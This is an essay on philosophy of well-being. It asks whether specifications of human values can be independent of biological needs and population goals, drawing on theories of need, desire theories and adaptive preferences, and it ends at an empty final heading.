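# Whether human values can be specified independently of biological needs and population-level goals

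## What would it mean to specify human values independently?

A specification of human values is an explicit statement, rule or formula that sets out what someone values or what is good for them. Philosophers write such specifications as theories of well-being, economists write them as rankings of preferences, and engineers now want them for machines that act on people's behalf. Most are abstract. For example, *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes six things that make a life better for the person living it: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. The list does not include food, sleep or health, or the survival or welfare of humanity.

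Whether such a description is independent of bodily needs and population-level goals depends on what "independently" means, and the word has several meanings. Fletcher's list depends on food in one sense, because nobody achieves much without eating, but not in another, because food isn't one of the six items on it.

### Values, needs and well-being

A value is something a person or group treats as worth pursuing or protecting, and by which they judge their options. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, shown in what a person chooses or says. Someone can prefer an aisle seat without valuing aisle seats in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that economists came to work with preferences because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe choices.

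A need, in the sense philosophers call categorical, is something a person must have to avoid harm, whether or not they want it. An instrumental need depends on a goal, so a person who decides to skip a concert no longer needs a ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* discusses claims of need as reasons for action, so "she needs water" apparently gives a reason to act as well as describing her body.

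Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is good as a means or good for somebody else. In ordinary speech the word mostly refers to health, but philosophers use it more broadly, and in their sense health is at most one part of well-being. In *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, Clark separates the question of what well-being is from the question of what a person needs in order to have it, just as asking what health is differs from asking whether smoking is bad for it. This distinction matters because food may be necessary for every good life without being part of what makes those lives good, in the way that a printed poem needs paper but the paper is not part of what makes the poem good.

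Flourishing is a life going well as a whole, often in the sense that a person develops and exercises human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being cautions that the word may tilt an account towards natural teleology, the idea that living things have ends built into them. Anyone who specifies the human good as "flourishing" may therefore be including some biological assumptions.

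A population-level goal is an aim for a group as a whole, such as its survival, its total well-being or how widely its members flourish. Utilitarians have such a goal, since they hold that the only moral requirement is to maximise total well-being. Philosophers have begun to ask whether a group can have well-being of its own, but a population-level goal doesn't presuppose that it can, because a group's total well-being is only the sum of its members' well-being.

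### Good for someone, good, and right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being distinguishes well-being from aesthetic and moral value, using the example of a Vermeer painting whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Similarly, giving to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question.

Not everyone accepts that "good for" is a separate notion. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that my having it is good. By contrast, Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard each hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008). In *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma surveys the arguments that one concept or the other is incoherent or superfluous,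 and finds that they are not decisive.

The dispute matters for population-level goals. On one view, which *Value Theory* calls agglomerative, what is good overall is just what one gets by adding up what is good for each person. If so, any need that belongs to each person's good turns up again in the good of the population. The view would take much more work to make precise, starting with whose good to add. (We do say that an outfit is bad for a tan line, and nobody wants tan lines in the sum.)

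What is right is a separate question from what is good. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) divides ethics into a theory of the right, which is about actions, and a theory of value, which is about states of affairs. Keeping a promise can be right, while pleasure can be good but not right. Clark adds that what is right doesn't follow automatically from what is good. Knowing that a choice is bad for someone doesn't settle whether anyone may stop her. That also depends on what else of value is at stake, and on whether the right action is the one that produces the most good or one that respects certain limits.

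### Five senses of independence

Arguments about whether morality is independent of natural fact have caused similar confusion, and Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, addresses it by distinguishing three claims: that true moral judgements correspond to special non-natural properties (ontological autonomy), that moral words mean something no naturalistic words mean (semantic autonomy), and that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises (logical autonomy). Pigden argues that logical autonomy doesn't entail semantic autonomy, and that neither entails ontological autonomy. So a person can accept the gap between "is" and "ought" and still think the world contains no peculiarly moral facts.

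Human values require a different distinction because biological needs and population-level goals can influence them, and acting on a value can in turn undermine those needs or goals.

| Sense | A specification is independent of needs or population goals if | A case that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | it need not mention them | "Get enough sleep" |
| Content | what makes it true does not include them | "Friendship is good for people because they need company" |
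| Origin | they did not produce the values | A love of cooking that began in hunger |
| Evidence | one can find the values out without studying them | "Her good is whatever keeps her body soundest" |
| Use | one can pursue it without damaging them | "Win the race, whatever it does to your heart" |

Several of these kinds of independence resemble positions in the literature. *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* shifts the is/ought debate from logic to the claim that ethical facts do not hold wholly in virtue of non-ethical ones, which is close to independence in content. *Metaethics and the Autonomy of Morality* discusses the thesis that non-moral claims are irrelevant to justifying basic ethical theories, which is a thesis about evidence. None of Pigden's three forms of autonomy corresponds to independence in use.

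None of the five guarantees any other. If an argument persuades someone to spend her life ending famine, her value is entirely about need, though her own hunger didn't produce it. The advice "Eat properly and see your friends" mentions needs, and following it doesn't harm them. People could tell that friendship was good for them long before anyone studied the need for company. If that need is what makes friendship good, they discovered the value without studying what it depends on.

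### The novelist

A novelist might rank finishing her book above everything else. She skips meals, sleeps four hours a night and writes for readers not yet born. When asked for her values, she says only that finishing the book comes first.

The novelist's sentence is independent of bodily needs and population goals in its wording, since it mentions neither. This kind of independence is the easiest to achieve, and whether a word appears is weak evidence of anything else. The logician A. N. Prior claimed to derive a moral conclusion from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. He concluded that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Pigden replied that the inference works just as well with "are hedgehogs" in place of "ought to be shot", so it doesn't depend on the moral word. Similarly, if the novelist adds that her book comes ahead of food,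 the remark follows from her ranking, but it would follow just as well with "chess" in place of "food".

Her ranking may well fail the test of origin. Suppose her first stories brought her the affection she had badly lacked as a child. Then a need produced her ambition, although she now ranks the book exactly as she would if the ambition had come from reading Flaubert. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) named the idea that a motive can outlast the need that started it.

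We can find out her current ranking by asking her, or by observing that she is at her desk at three in the morning, without knowing what her body needs. This works less well for the ranking she would have if she were fully informed, which some philosophers think is what matters for her well-being, because she would then have to know what a year of missed meals does to a body. What she says at three in the morning may also partly reflect a lack of sleep.

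Independence in use appears to fail, in a slightly odd way, for a writer who puts finishing her book first, because she is harming herself. Her ranking gives her reason to eat as much as finishing the book requires, so if she faints over the manuscript, she has misjudged her own priorities. But it gives her no reason to eat for her own sake, so by that ranking she should accept lasting damage to her health for a small improvement to the last chapter. Her effect on the population is negligible as long as she is the only one. If everybody adopted the same ranking, each with a book of their own, nobody would be growing food, and the next century's readers might never be born.

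The main difficulty is content, because her sentence has two readings. It can be a report of what she values, in which case her attitudes and choices make it true, and her hunger does not. Her wish for future readers is also a fact about her, and would still be one if humanity died out tomorrow. It can also be a claim that getting what she wants is *good for her*. Since she wants those readers, the truth of that claim depends partly on the survival of a population that reads.

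Someone might also deny that the book is good for her at all. It could be a fine novel, and good for everyone who reads it, but bad for the woman who wrote it. Deciding whether it was bad for her requires a theory of well-being.

### Listing what is good and explaining why

Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, or would want if better informed. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. A hedonist would ask the novelist how pleasant her life is, including the hunger, and a desire theorist would ask whether she finishes. An objective list theorist might count the achievement as good for her and, with a longer list than Fletcher's,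 the ruined health as bad for her.

The classification is standard, but it has critics. Clark objects that the third family just collects whatever doesn't fit the other two. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, raises a more relevant objection, that the classification doesn't separate which things are good for a person from why they are good. Both Woodard and Fletcher take this distinction from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Fletcher illustrates it by comparing the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them, which explains why actions are wrong without saying which ones are. He thinks the desire theory is also explanatory. It says that things are good for someone because she desires them, but we still have to find out what she desires.

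Woodard proposes sorting the two sorts of answer separately. Lists fall into four groups, according to whether every item must be an experience and whether every item must satisfy a desire. Explanations also come in four groups:

- subjective ones, which appeal only to the person's own attitudes
- objective ones, which appeal to objective values, perhaps along with other things
- naturalist ones, which appeal to neither, but for example to biological function
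- the view that no general explanation exists

That makes at least sixteen combinations, though Woodard doesn't claim that all of them are attractive.

A theory of what is good for people can depend on bodily needs through its list of goods or through its explanation of why they are good. A hedonist might say that pleasure is the only good, and that it is good because it fulfils our nature. If "our nature" means our biology, that theory depends on biology even though its wording doesn't mention it. Conversely, someone could list health, which is a bodily need, but explain that it is good for a person purely because she wants it. Fletcher's list of six goods doesn't by itself show whether they depend on bodily needs. Friendship might be on it because people need it, because it perfects human nature, or for no further reason.

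If there is no general explanation, we have to ask about each good separately, and the answer for friendship may differ from the answer for knowledge.

Woodard also questions how abstract such lists are. Broccoli is good for some people and bad for those allergic to it, so philosophers looking for what is good in itself turn to more general terms like "pleasure" and "friendship", expecting these to be good for everyone. He suspects that this habit comes from confusing the two questions, and that it hides the possibility that different things are good in themselves for different people. On the face of it, a person benefits from particular friendships more than from friendship in general. A list of particulars might include the novelist's Thursday lunch with an old friend, and its wording would then mention food again.

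## What is a biological need, and does naming one already assume a value?

People who say that human values depend on biological needs usually assume that we can identify the needs first. But we may only be able to tell what someone needs by first deciding what would make her life go well. Basing values on needs would then just mean basing them on other values. This section therefore asks whether needs depend on values, in two of the five senses of independence, content (whether a value is part of what makes a claim of need true) and evidence (whether anyone could establish the claim without relying on a value).

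### Needed for what?

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that claims of need are always incomplete. "A needs X" is short for "A needs X in order to Y", and once we know what Y is, the only interesting questions are about Y. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary needs a hat to avoid getting sunburnt, so the hat matters only if sunburn does. Barry conceded that when people talk about human needs, the context often narrows Y to something like health, but he thought this made no difference. On his view, anyone who says that people need food has already assumed some end that the food serves.

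David Wiggins replied that in the categorical sense of "need", the word's meaning already fixes the end as avoiding harm. *Absolute Biological Needs* (McLeod 2014) recounts his example of a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. We might answer that he doesn't need £200, because he doesn't need the suit. If Barry were right, the man could refute us by naming an occasion for wearing it, but he would be deliberately misunderstanding us. He has to show that his life will be blighted without the suit. Wiggins defines this sense of "need" by saying that I need something if, as things actually are, I must have it to avoid harm.

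This answers Barry only in part, because a goal built into the meaning of "need" is still a goal. Barry could reply that harm is what matters, and that "need" is a convenient way of mentioning it. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, comes close to saying so. He thinks that "need" works like "must" and always means that some standard requires the thing. It has this meaning in "Hillary needs water", "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" and "triangles need three sides", though the standards differ. Unlike Barry, Fletcher denies that every need serves a goal. But he concludes that if the important needs are whatever people must have to avoid harm, we could say everything we want to say about them with the words "harm" and "well-being".

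Another reply to Barry doesn't rely on the meaning of the word "need". McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, points out that we can answer the question "what for?" without mentioning anyone's goal. A plant needs water, or it will die. Its death would be an outcome, not a purpose, and the plant needs the water whether or not anybody cares. Newborn babies need milk before they have any goals. Liss, who defends the opposite view that needs depend on goals, accepts the awkward consequence that a man who intends to starve himself to death, and so doesn't want food, doesn't need it. McLeod argues the reverse: a hunger striker knows that he needs food whatever he wants, and that knowledge is part of what makes his protest intelligible. This seems right, and it's hard to see how Liss could explain why the protest alarms anyone.

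So some needs don't depend on goals, but they may still depend on values. McLeod thinks this varies with the kind of need. What an organism must have to survive is a purely empirical matter. What it must have to avoid harm depends on a standard of health or normal functioning, and what it must have to flourish depends on a standard of excellence. Both standards are evaluative. Wiggins agrees about harm, which he thinks we can judge only by reference to some idea of well-being.

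McLeod's value-free needs exist, but there are few of them. An unconscious patient on a feeding tube may have everything she needs to survive, but few people would say her life is going well. To derive values such as friendship or freedom from human needs, one has to count more than survival as a need, which requires a standard for judging harm. Even for survival, the fact that the patient will die without water doesn't by itself imply that someone ought to give her some. McLeod leaves open whether a need gives anyone a reason to meet it.

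### Insulin

Wiggins distinguishes several ways in which needs differ, and insulin illustrates them. A woman with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin and will die without it, so the harm is grave. If she has a month's supply in the fridge, her need is just as grave but not urgent, because nobody has to act tonight. The need is entrenched, because she can't get rid of it by changing her mind or her habits. It is also scarcely substitutable, since one brand may do as well as another but nothing else does what insulin does. And it is basic, which for Wiggins means that it results from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment or a fact about the human constitution. Wiggins calls a need vital if the harm is bad in a way that is entrenched and scarcely substitutable, and he thinks vital needs are the ones that matter morally.

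Most people will never need to inject insulin, so a need can be vital without being universal. McLeod says much the same about dialysis.

Doctors can establish most of what makes something a need without a theory of the good life, including how soon a woman with diabetes will fall ill without insulin and whether another drug would work. Judging how serious the harm is does require a view of what matters in life, though we hardly notice this with insulin because the harm is death. Crooked teeth may be as entrenched as diabetes, and only a brace will straighten them, but whether a teenager *needs* the brace depends partly on how much a straight smile matters.

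Harry Frankfurt classifies needs by their relation to desire. A free volitional need comes from a desire the person could choose not to have, such as a wish to own a boat. A constrained volitional need comes from a desire the person can't get rid of, as in addiction. A non-volitional need, such as a sick person's need for medicine, doesn't depend on desire. According to Frankfurt, going without harms a person only in the last two cases, so only those needs have a special moral claim.

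Frankfurt would apparently say that if the novelist who puts her book above everything could stop wanting to finish it, her need for time and paper is her own "concoction". Fardell, in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, objects that people can't give up their deepest commitments at will. Someone who merely set out on a career may drop it, but for a person truly committed to painting, nothing else would make up for losing it. Fardell calls what such commitments require "personal needs", and counts them as categorical although they are neither minimal nor shared by everyone. This stretches the term, since Fardell doesn't define categorical needs by harm. But if the novelist's need to finish her book is one of them, it exists because of something she values, and biology explains very little of it.

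### What life would be like without it

Wiggins's definition also has trouble with ordinary cases. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) imagines that you wake up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. Warm clothes, a campfire or a dune buggy would each save you. Since you could survive without any one of them, Wiggins has to say that you need none of them, only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". His definition also implies that you need to skip a painful dental appointment tomorrow, because skipping it is the only way to avoid harm at that time. And it can't explain why you need to stay away from a bomb with a 70% chance of exploding, since you might stand beside it and be fine.

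Wiggins also never says exactly what harm is. If harm meant being below some minimum level of well-being, a drug that relieved most of a patient's pain but left her below the minimum would not count as something she needed.

Colton proposes comparing how a person's life would go with the thing and without it. She needs it if both of these are true:

1. Without it, some stretch of her life from now on would be unsatisfactory, and worse than the same stretch would be with it.
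2. Without it, her life from now on would be worse in total.

Suppose we score each day out of ten and call five satisfactory. If she has a bad headache, today is a three without a painkiller and a six with one, and nothing later makes up for the difference, so she needs the painkiller. Going to the dentist would make tomorrow a three instead of a six, so skipping the appointment meets the first condition. But skipping it would cause months of toothache, so it fails the second condition, and she doesn't need to skip it.

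For risks, Colton replaces these values with expected values, which weight each way her life might go by its probability. Staying away from the bomb improves her prospects even if it would not have harmed her. If the thing she needs lies in the future, it must be highly probable now that the comparison will favour that thing when the time comes.

Colton accepts an odd result of the analysis. Suppose an airline passenger agrees at 9 a.m. to take a later flight in exchange for cash. At that point she needs the cash, because without it her day would be worse and nothing would compensate. By the afternoon the tedious wait is over, and she no longer needs the money, which is now just a luxury. I doubt anyone's idea of need is precise enough to rule this out.

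On this account, values are part of what makes a claim of need true, because the claim depends on a measure of how well a life is going and a level that counts as satisfactory. Colton leaves both open, though he suggests that a satisfactory life is one that is going well in the ordinary sense, which is a higher standard than "minimally decent". An example from Fletcher makes a very low level implausible. Felipe is flourishing when he contracts an illness that won't kill or incapacitate him but will leave him with long periods of moderate pain unless he has a transplant. He seems to need the transplant, even though he would still be above any bare minimum without it.

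People can hand out painkillers without first settling on a theory of well-being, because every plausible theory counts a severe headache as bad. The theories disagree about other questions, such as whether a contented person without close friends is missing something she needs.

### Three ways to draw up the list

David Braybrooke, David Miller, and Len Doyal with Ian Gough have each proposed a test for which needs matter.

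| Account | What people need is whatever they must have to | Examples | Where it goes beyond biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braybrooke | act as citizen, parent, householder and worker | food, rest, companionship, education, sexual activity, recreation | the roles are social |
| Doyal and Gough | take part in social life without serious impairment | physical health and autonomy | autonomy includes understanding one's culture and having real options |
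| Miller | live a minimally decent life in their own society | food everywhere, literacy in technologically advanced societies | local norms determine what counts as decent |

Doyal and Gough's theory shows most clearly where defining a need assumes a value. Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds* that they begin with an ethical argument. They define serious harm as fundamental disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good, and they think everyone pursues that vision by taking part in some form of social life. Taking part requires a working body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose, so they conclude that physical health and autonomy are the two basic needs.

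The next step, identifying "intermediate needs", is empirical. Something counts as one only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. Doyal and Gough list eleven categories, including clean water, protective housing, a secure childhood and economic security. They leave out sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without sex, but Braybrooke includes sexual activity. The lists may differ because they use different tests, rather than because of a disagreement about human nature, since one of Braybrooke's four roles is that of a parent.

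Once Doyal and Gough have chosen the goal that needs serve, doctors and anthropologists can find out most of what people need to reach it without any further view about the good life. In their theory, the evidence about what people need is therefore fairly independent of values, but the definition of a need still depends on the value placed on that goal.

Miller's account goes furthest beyond biology. In his view, a woman in Stockholm who can't read lacks something she needs, even if she is perfectly healthy, whereas a herder in a society without writing may not need to read. Miller denies that this makes needs less objective. Given a society's norms, whether someone can live decently there without reading is a matter of fact.

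Much of the variation between societies is less of a problem than it looks, because it is in the satisfiers, the particular things that meet a need, rather than in the need itself. A Bedouin might say he needs camels, and a New Yorker might say she needs the subway, but both need to get around. Everybody needs protection from environmental hazards, which calls for different precautions in the Arctic than in places with malaria. Doyal and Gough add an intermediate level, the characteristics that satisfiers share across cultures. Rice and bread both supply calories, and we can estimate how many calories a group requires without knowing which they eat.

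The distinction can also explain away too much. If a man says he needs a sword, we can call the sword a satisfier of the need for security, and with enough ingenuity we could do the same for almost anything people say they need.

Soper (1993), in a review that shares its title with Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need*, raises a more general version of this worry. Hardly anyone denies that people need to avoid serious harm, but a government can't work out from that what to provide. The more exactly theorists describe the harm, the greater the risk that they are presenting their own culture's idea of a good life as a universal need. Soper is sympathetic to the project, partly because she thinks people can easily use respect for cultural difference to excuse their indifference to others' deprivation. But she observes that Doyal and Gough presuppose a consensus on what a normal, flourishing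 and unharmed human being is. They defend this by saying that otherwise we would find nothing wrong with Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs, sex and ignorance keep everyone content.

The citizens in Huxley's Brave New World are well fed and mostly healthy, but they lack the ability to think for themselves. Calling that an unmet need relies on the value of autonomy, so the example counts against treating their needs as purely biological.

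Doyal argues, and Gough agrees, that relativists reject universal standards and then use them to defend their own favoured view of the world. Someone who prefers cultural pluralism to dictatorship presumably thinks people fare better under pluralism, and then has to say what faring better is. This is a good reply, but it shows only that relativists need some universal standard, not that they need Doyal and Gough's. Their evidence about depression bears more directly on Soper's worry. People in very different cultures explain depression in incompatible ways, but sufferers share symptoms such as hopelessness and lack of energy, and become disabled in similar ways. That is fairly specific, and it doesn't seem to project one culture's ideals. Similar evidence would be harder to find for what Doyal and Gough call critical autonomy, the capacity to question the rules of one's own culture and work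 to change them.

Gough also says that experts mustn't settle the list alone, because people know things about their own lives that experts don't. He accepts much of a criticism by Des Gasper, who thinks that critical autonomy is too much to derive from the idea of avoiding harm. Gasper also thinks the theory is too narrow, because it leaves out parts of life such as sex and religion.

### Griffin's scholars

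Even with an agreed list of needs, we would still have to decide how much they matter compared with everything else. James Griffin (1986) imagined a group of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment that would improve their health. The equipment meets a need, but the scholars would rather have the library extension, which meets only an informed desire that depends on their particular aims as scholars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin thought it would be odd to say anyone had an obligation to give them the equipment instead. Since the choice affects their own well-being, they should decide which option matters more.

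Griffin seems right about this, and the case is a counterexample to the rule that needs always come before desires. It also shows that we couldn't work out what is best for the scholars from a complete list of their needs, because we would also have to know what they care about. Colton likewise thinks that people sometimes rationally give up something they need for a larger luxury.

But the case shows less about need than it seems to. In Wiggins's terms, the equipment is very different from insulin, because going without it isn't grave or urgent and the scholars can easily take a walk instead. They need exercise, and a treadmill is only one way to get it. So they have ranked books above one convenient way of looking after their health, not above health itself.

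Suppose instead that the money would otherwise buy insulin for one of the twenty scholars. If the other nineteen voted for the library, she would still have a serious complaint, and Griffin's remark about whose well-being is at issue would now support her. A utilitarian could agree that the complaint is serious, because she would lose so much well-being by dying, but deny that the word "need" adds anything to that explanation. If she voted for the library herself, her colleagues might respect her choice, as people sometimes respect a hunger striker's, but they could hardly say that she didn't need the insulin.

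## Can a person's own desires or pleasures specify what is good for them?

On a desire theory, insulin is good for the scholar only if it gets her something she wants. If she wants to be alive next year, she voted against her own good when she voted against insulin. But if she wants the library more than anything her survival would bring, the vote was good for her, even though she needs the insulin.

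Desire theories are the strongest case for independence. They define a person's good as getting what she wants, and neither this definition nor the explanation behind it mentions health or society. The theory therefore appears to be independent of needs in content as well as in wording. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), the desire must actually come true, and feeling satisfied isn't enough. For example, someone who wants to have climbed Everest doesn't get what she wants by merely believing that she has.

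The simplest form of the theory has well-known counterexamples. Philosophers have repaired it in several ways, but it is difficult to do so without reintroducing needs.

### The cellist's blood pressure

Suppose a fifty-year-old amateur cellist has high blood pressure. He feels well and doesn't care about his health. His doctor offers him pills that would make a stroke less likely.

On the simplest version, only the desires he actually has determine what is good for him. He has no desire for healthy arteries, so they are not good for him in themselves. But he wants to go on playing, and a stroke could cost him the use of his left hand, so the pills are good for him as a means. Most people who are indifferent to health want many things that illness would prevent. On this theory, nearly everyone therefore has reason to look after their body, although the body has no importance of its own. The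 exceptions are people like the novelist, who would accept lasting damage for a better last chapter.

It also matters when the cellist has his desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an angry boy whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. If only present desires count, pulling the trigger may be best for him. Most desire theorists therefore count desires over a whole life. For the cellist, these would include his wish, after a stroke, to speak clearly again.

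Adding up a person's satisfied desires doesn't work as a measure of what is good for them. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning. The drug is free and always available, so an addict would satisfy thousands of extra desires, and it's hard to believe that this would improve anyone's life. Parfit's solution was to count only "global" desires, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, such as the desire most people have not to be addicts.

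Other versions appeal to what the cellist would want if he knew more. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick, who ended up a hedonist, considered defining a person's good as what he would want now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and fully imagined what each would be like. James Griffin counted the desires a person forms by appreciating the nature of what he desires. If the cellist fully imagined trying to play with a hand that no longer obeyed him, he would probably want the pills. If he still didn't care, neither formula would give him any reason to.

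In Peter Railton's version, published in 1986, what is good for the cellist is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and rational. If the test were only what the informed man would want for himself, a check-up would not count as good for the cellist, because the informed man already knows what the doctor would find. Railton's version avoids this result, since the informed man can still want the actual cellist to want a check-up, which may be very good for him. The informed man might also want him to take the pills without ever becoming interested in his arteries.

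In Railton's own example, Lonnie feels miserable while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie partly because of the state of his body, so his good isn't independent of biology in any simple way. But biology enters only as one of the facts that Lonnie-Plus takes into account. If Lonnie-Plus knew all about the dehydration and still preferred that Lonnie have the milk, the milk would be better for him.

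Suppose the cellist would want healthy arteries for their own sake if he were informed, but in fact doesn't want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a real desire theorist has to say that healthy arteries don't benefit him, because they fulfill no desire he has. Anyone who says they do benefit him holds an objective list theory and is using informed desires as evidence of what belongs on the list. Railton would answer that a person's good must at least be something that person would find attractive if rational and informed, which an ordinary objective list doesn't guarantee. This is a real difference between the two theories, but Railton's is still much further from the simple formula than its name suggests.

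### Mistakes and strangers

People often want things because they have made a mistake. Bernard Williams described a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it's gin, when it is petrol. A theorist of actual desires can deal with this case easily, because the man wants gin, not petrol, and wants the contents of the glass only as a means to drinking gin.

Ignorance is harder to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or work outside as a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what either job would be like, so he stays. His wish to stay doesn't rest on a mistake about how to get something else he wants, yet he might be much better off as a gardener. Only an informed-desire theory can account for this. But such a theory gives up independence in evidence, since nobody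 can work out what the cellist would want if he understood strokes without first learning about strokes.

Another objection is that people want things that have nothing to do with their own lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is cured long after Parfit has forgotten him. If a person's good is whatever he wants, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which is absurd. Counting only the desires he would have with more information doesn't avoid this result, because his desire didn't depend on a mistake.

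One reply is to count only desires about one's own life, a view Parfit called the Success Theory. It excludes the wish about the stranger and most wishes for humanity as a whole, such as a wish that people will still exist in a thousand years. But the line is hard to draw. Parfit also considered an exile who never learns that his children's lives have gone badly. If this is partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed at something he wanted to do with his own life, and the Success Theory implies that this is bad for him. The novelist's wish for future readers is similar, since it is partly about her own book.

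A desire theorist could instead require that the person know the desire has come true. This also excludes the stranger, but it implies that the exile can't be harmed or benefited by what he never learns about his children, nor the novelist by readers born after her death. The theory is then close to hedonism.

### Grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that if this really is the man's nature, a good life for him is one planned around counting grass. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all about her alternatives and still wants above all to count the grass at Harvard. The entry treats disagreement about this case as fundamental, because some people will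 accept that grass-counting is best for her and others never will.

The grass-counter has enough food and shelter. People who think her life is going badly usually mean that she lacks friends or is wasting her talent, so the example tests whether desire theories need a list of goods more than whether they need to include bodily needs.

A desire theory can still depend on needs if it limits which desires count. Rawls said that we would first look for another explanation of a desire to count blades of grass, such as neurosis, and the encyclopedia entry likewise accepts that counting grass is good for someone only if that person isn't neurotic. If neurosis is a failure of healthy functioning, the theory counts only desires that come from a healthy mind, so it includes a standard of health.

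Richard Brandt (1979) tried to avoid this by defining a defective desire without relying on an idea of health. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, with nobody praising or blaming her. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment. If the grass-counter's desire comes from a forgotten fear of company, it might fade once she understood that. If it didn't, Brandt would have no grounds for calling it neurotic.

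### Shrunken desires

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they're sour. People also stop wanting what they can't have, often without noticing, and Elster called the result an adaptive preference. If well-being means getting what one wants, a person who has learned to want very little can have a high level of well-being despite being deprived.

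Amartya Sen thought this was an alarming basis for policy. He cited a survey of widows and widowers in Bengal in 1944, the year after the famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about 2.5% of the widows did. Sen didn't believe the widows were healthier. The survey recorded how people judged their health, not what they wanted, but someone who doesn't think she is ill has little reason to want treatment.

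Martha Nussbaum's example in *Women and Human Development* (2000) concerns desire more directly. She describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't consider themselves malnourished and hadn't protested about their conditions. After a government programme brought them together and gave them information, they began demanding clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

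These cases seem to show that some desires are defective, but the defect is less clear. Suppose a forty-year-old man stops wanting to be an Olympic sprinter because he knows he never will be. His desire has shrunk to fit his circumstances, just as a hungry woman's desire for food might, but that doesn't seem to be a problem. The obvious difference is that she needs the food and he doesn't need the medal. Serene Khader (2011) includes this difference in her definition, which requires that the adaptive preferences that should worry us be inconsistent with basic flourishing. Anyone who calls a desire "adapted" in Khader's sense therefore assumes a standard of what people need, and can't also claim that desires alone specify a person's good.

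Elster's approach was procedural, so it doesn't require a view about what people need. He didn't count a desire as adaptive if someone shaped it deliberately or if it changed because she learned something. He suggested that adaptive changes, unlike changes from learning, reverse when circumstances do. If a woman comes to like village life only because she can't leave, she should lose the taste when she can leave and regain it when she is trapped again, but she should keep what she has learned from living elsewhere. He also argued that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to, necessity can't be what makes her want it.

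A procedure of this kind gives the right answer for Nussbaum's women, provided that they would go on wanting clean water whatever happened to the supply. It also explains the case of the sprinter, who has apparently learned something about his physical abilities. But the procedure can't guarantee the right answer. If one of the women had heard all the facts, tried a better diet and gone back contentedly to too little food, her desire would pass Elster's test, though Nussbaum would still say that she was badly off.

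The desire theory also has trouble with people who deliberately limit their desires. The Happier Lives Institute describes Michael Plant's objection to theories on which a person chooses the desires that matter. She could make her life go as well as possible by choosing to want only what is trivially easy to get, such as having hair. A desire theorist can reply that people can't change their deepest desires like this. That is true of most people, but it doesn't explain why making such a change would be a bad idea if they could.

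Evidence on health shows that adapted desires are hard to recognise in practice. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,008 people in the UK and the US to choose between two lives of equal length. One combined poor physical health with feeling happy, satisfied with life or that what they did was worthwhile, depending on the version of the question. The other combined excellent health with the absence of that feeling. Answers split almost evenly, with 50.4% in the UK and 53.7% in the US choosing the life with poor health for themselves.

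Other things equal, respondents who rated their physical health as poor were about 34 percentage points more likely to choose the happy, unhealthy life than those who rated it excellent. Adler and colleagues also told a random half of the sample that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. When respondents chose for themselves, this information made an estimated difference of 7 points in the US and a statistically insignificant 2 points in the UK.

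A critic of desire theories might say that people in poor health have given up on being healthy, but they also know what poor health is like, so their preference may be better informed. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned that people are too quick to dismiss disabled people's contentment as mere adaptation. The survey can't resolve this disagreement because it compared different people at one time. Elster's test would require following the same people as they fell ill and recovered.

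### Which informed self?

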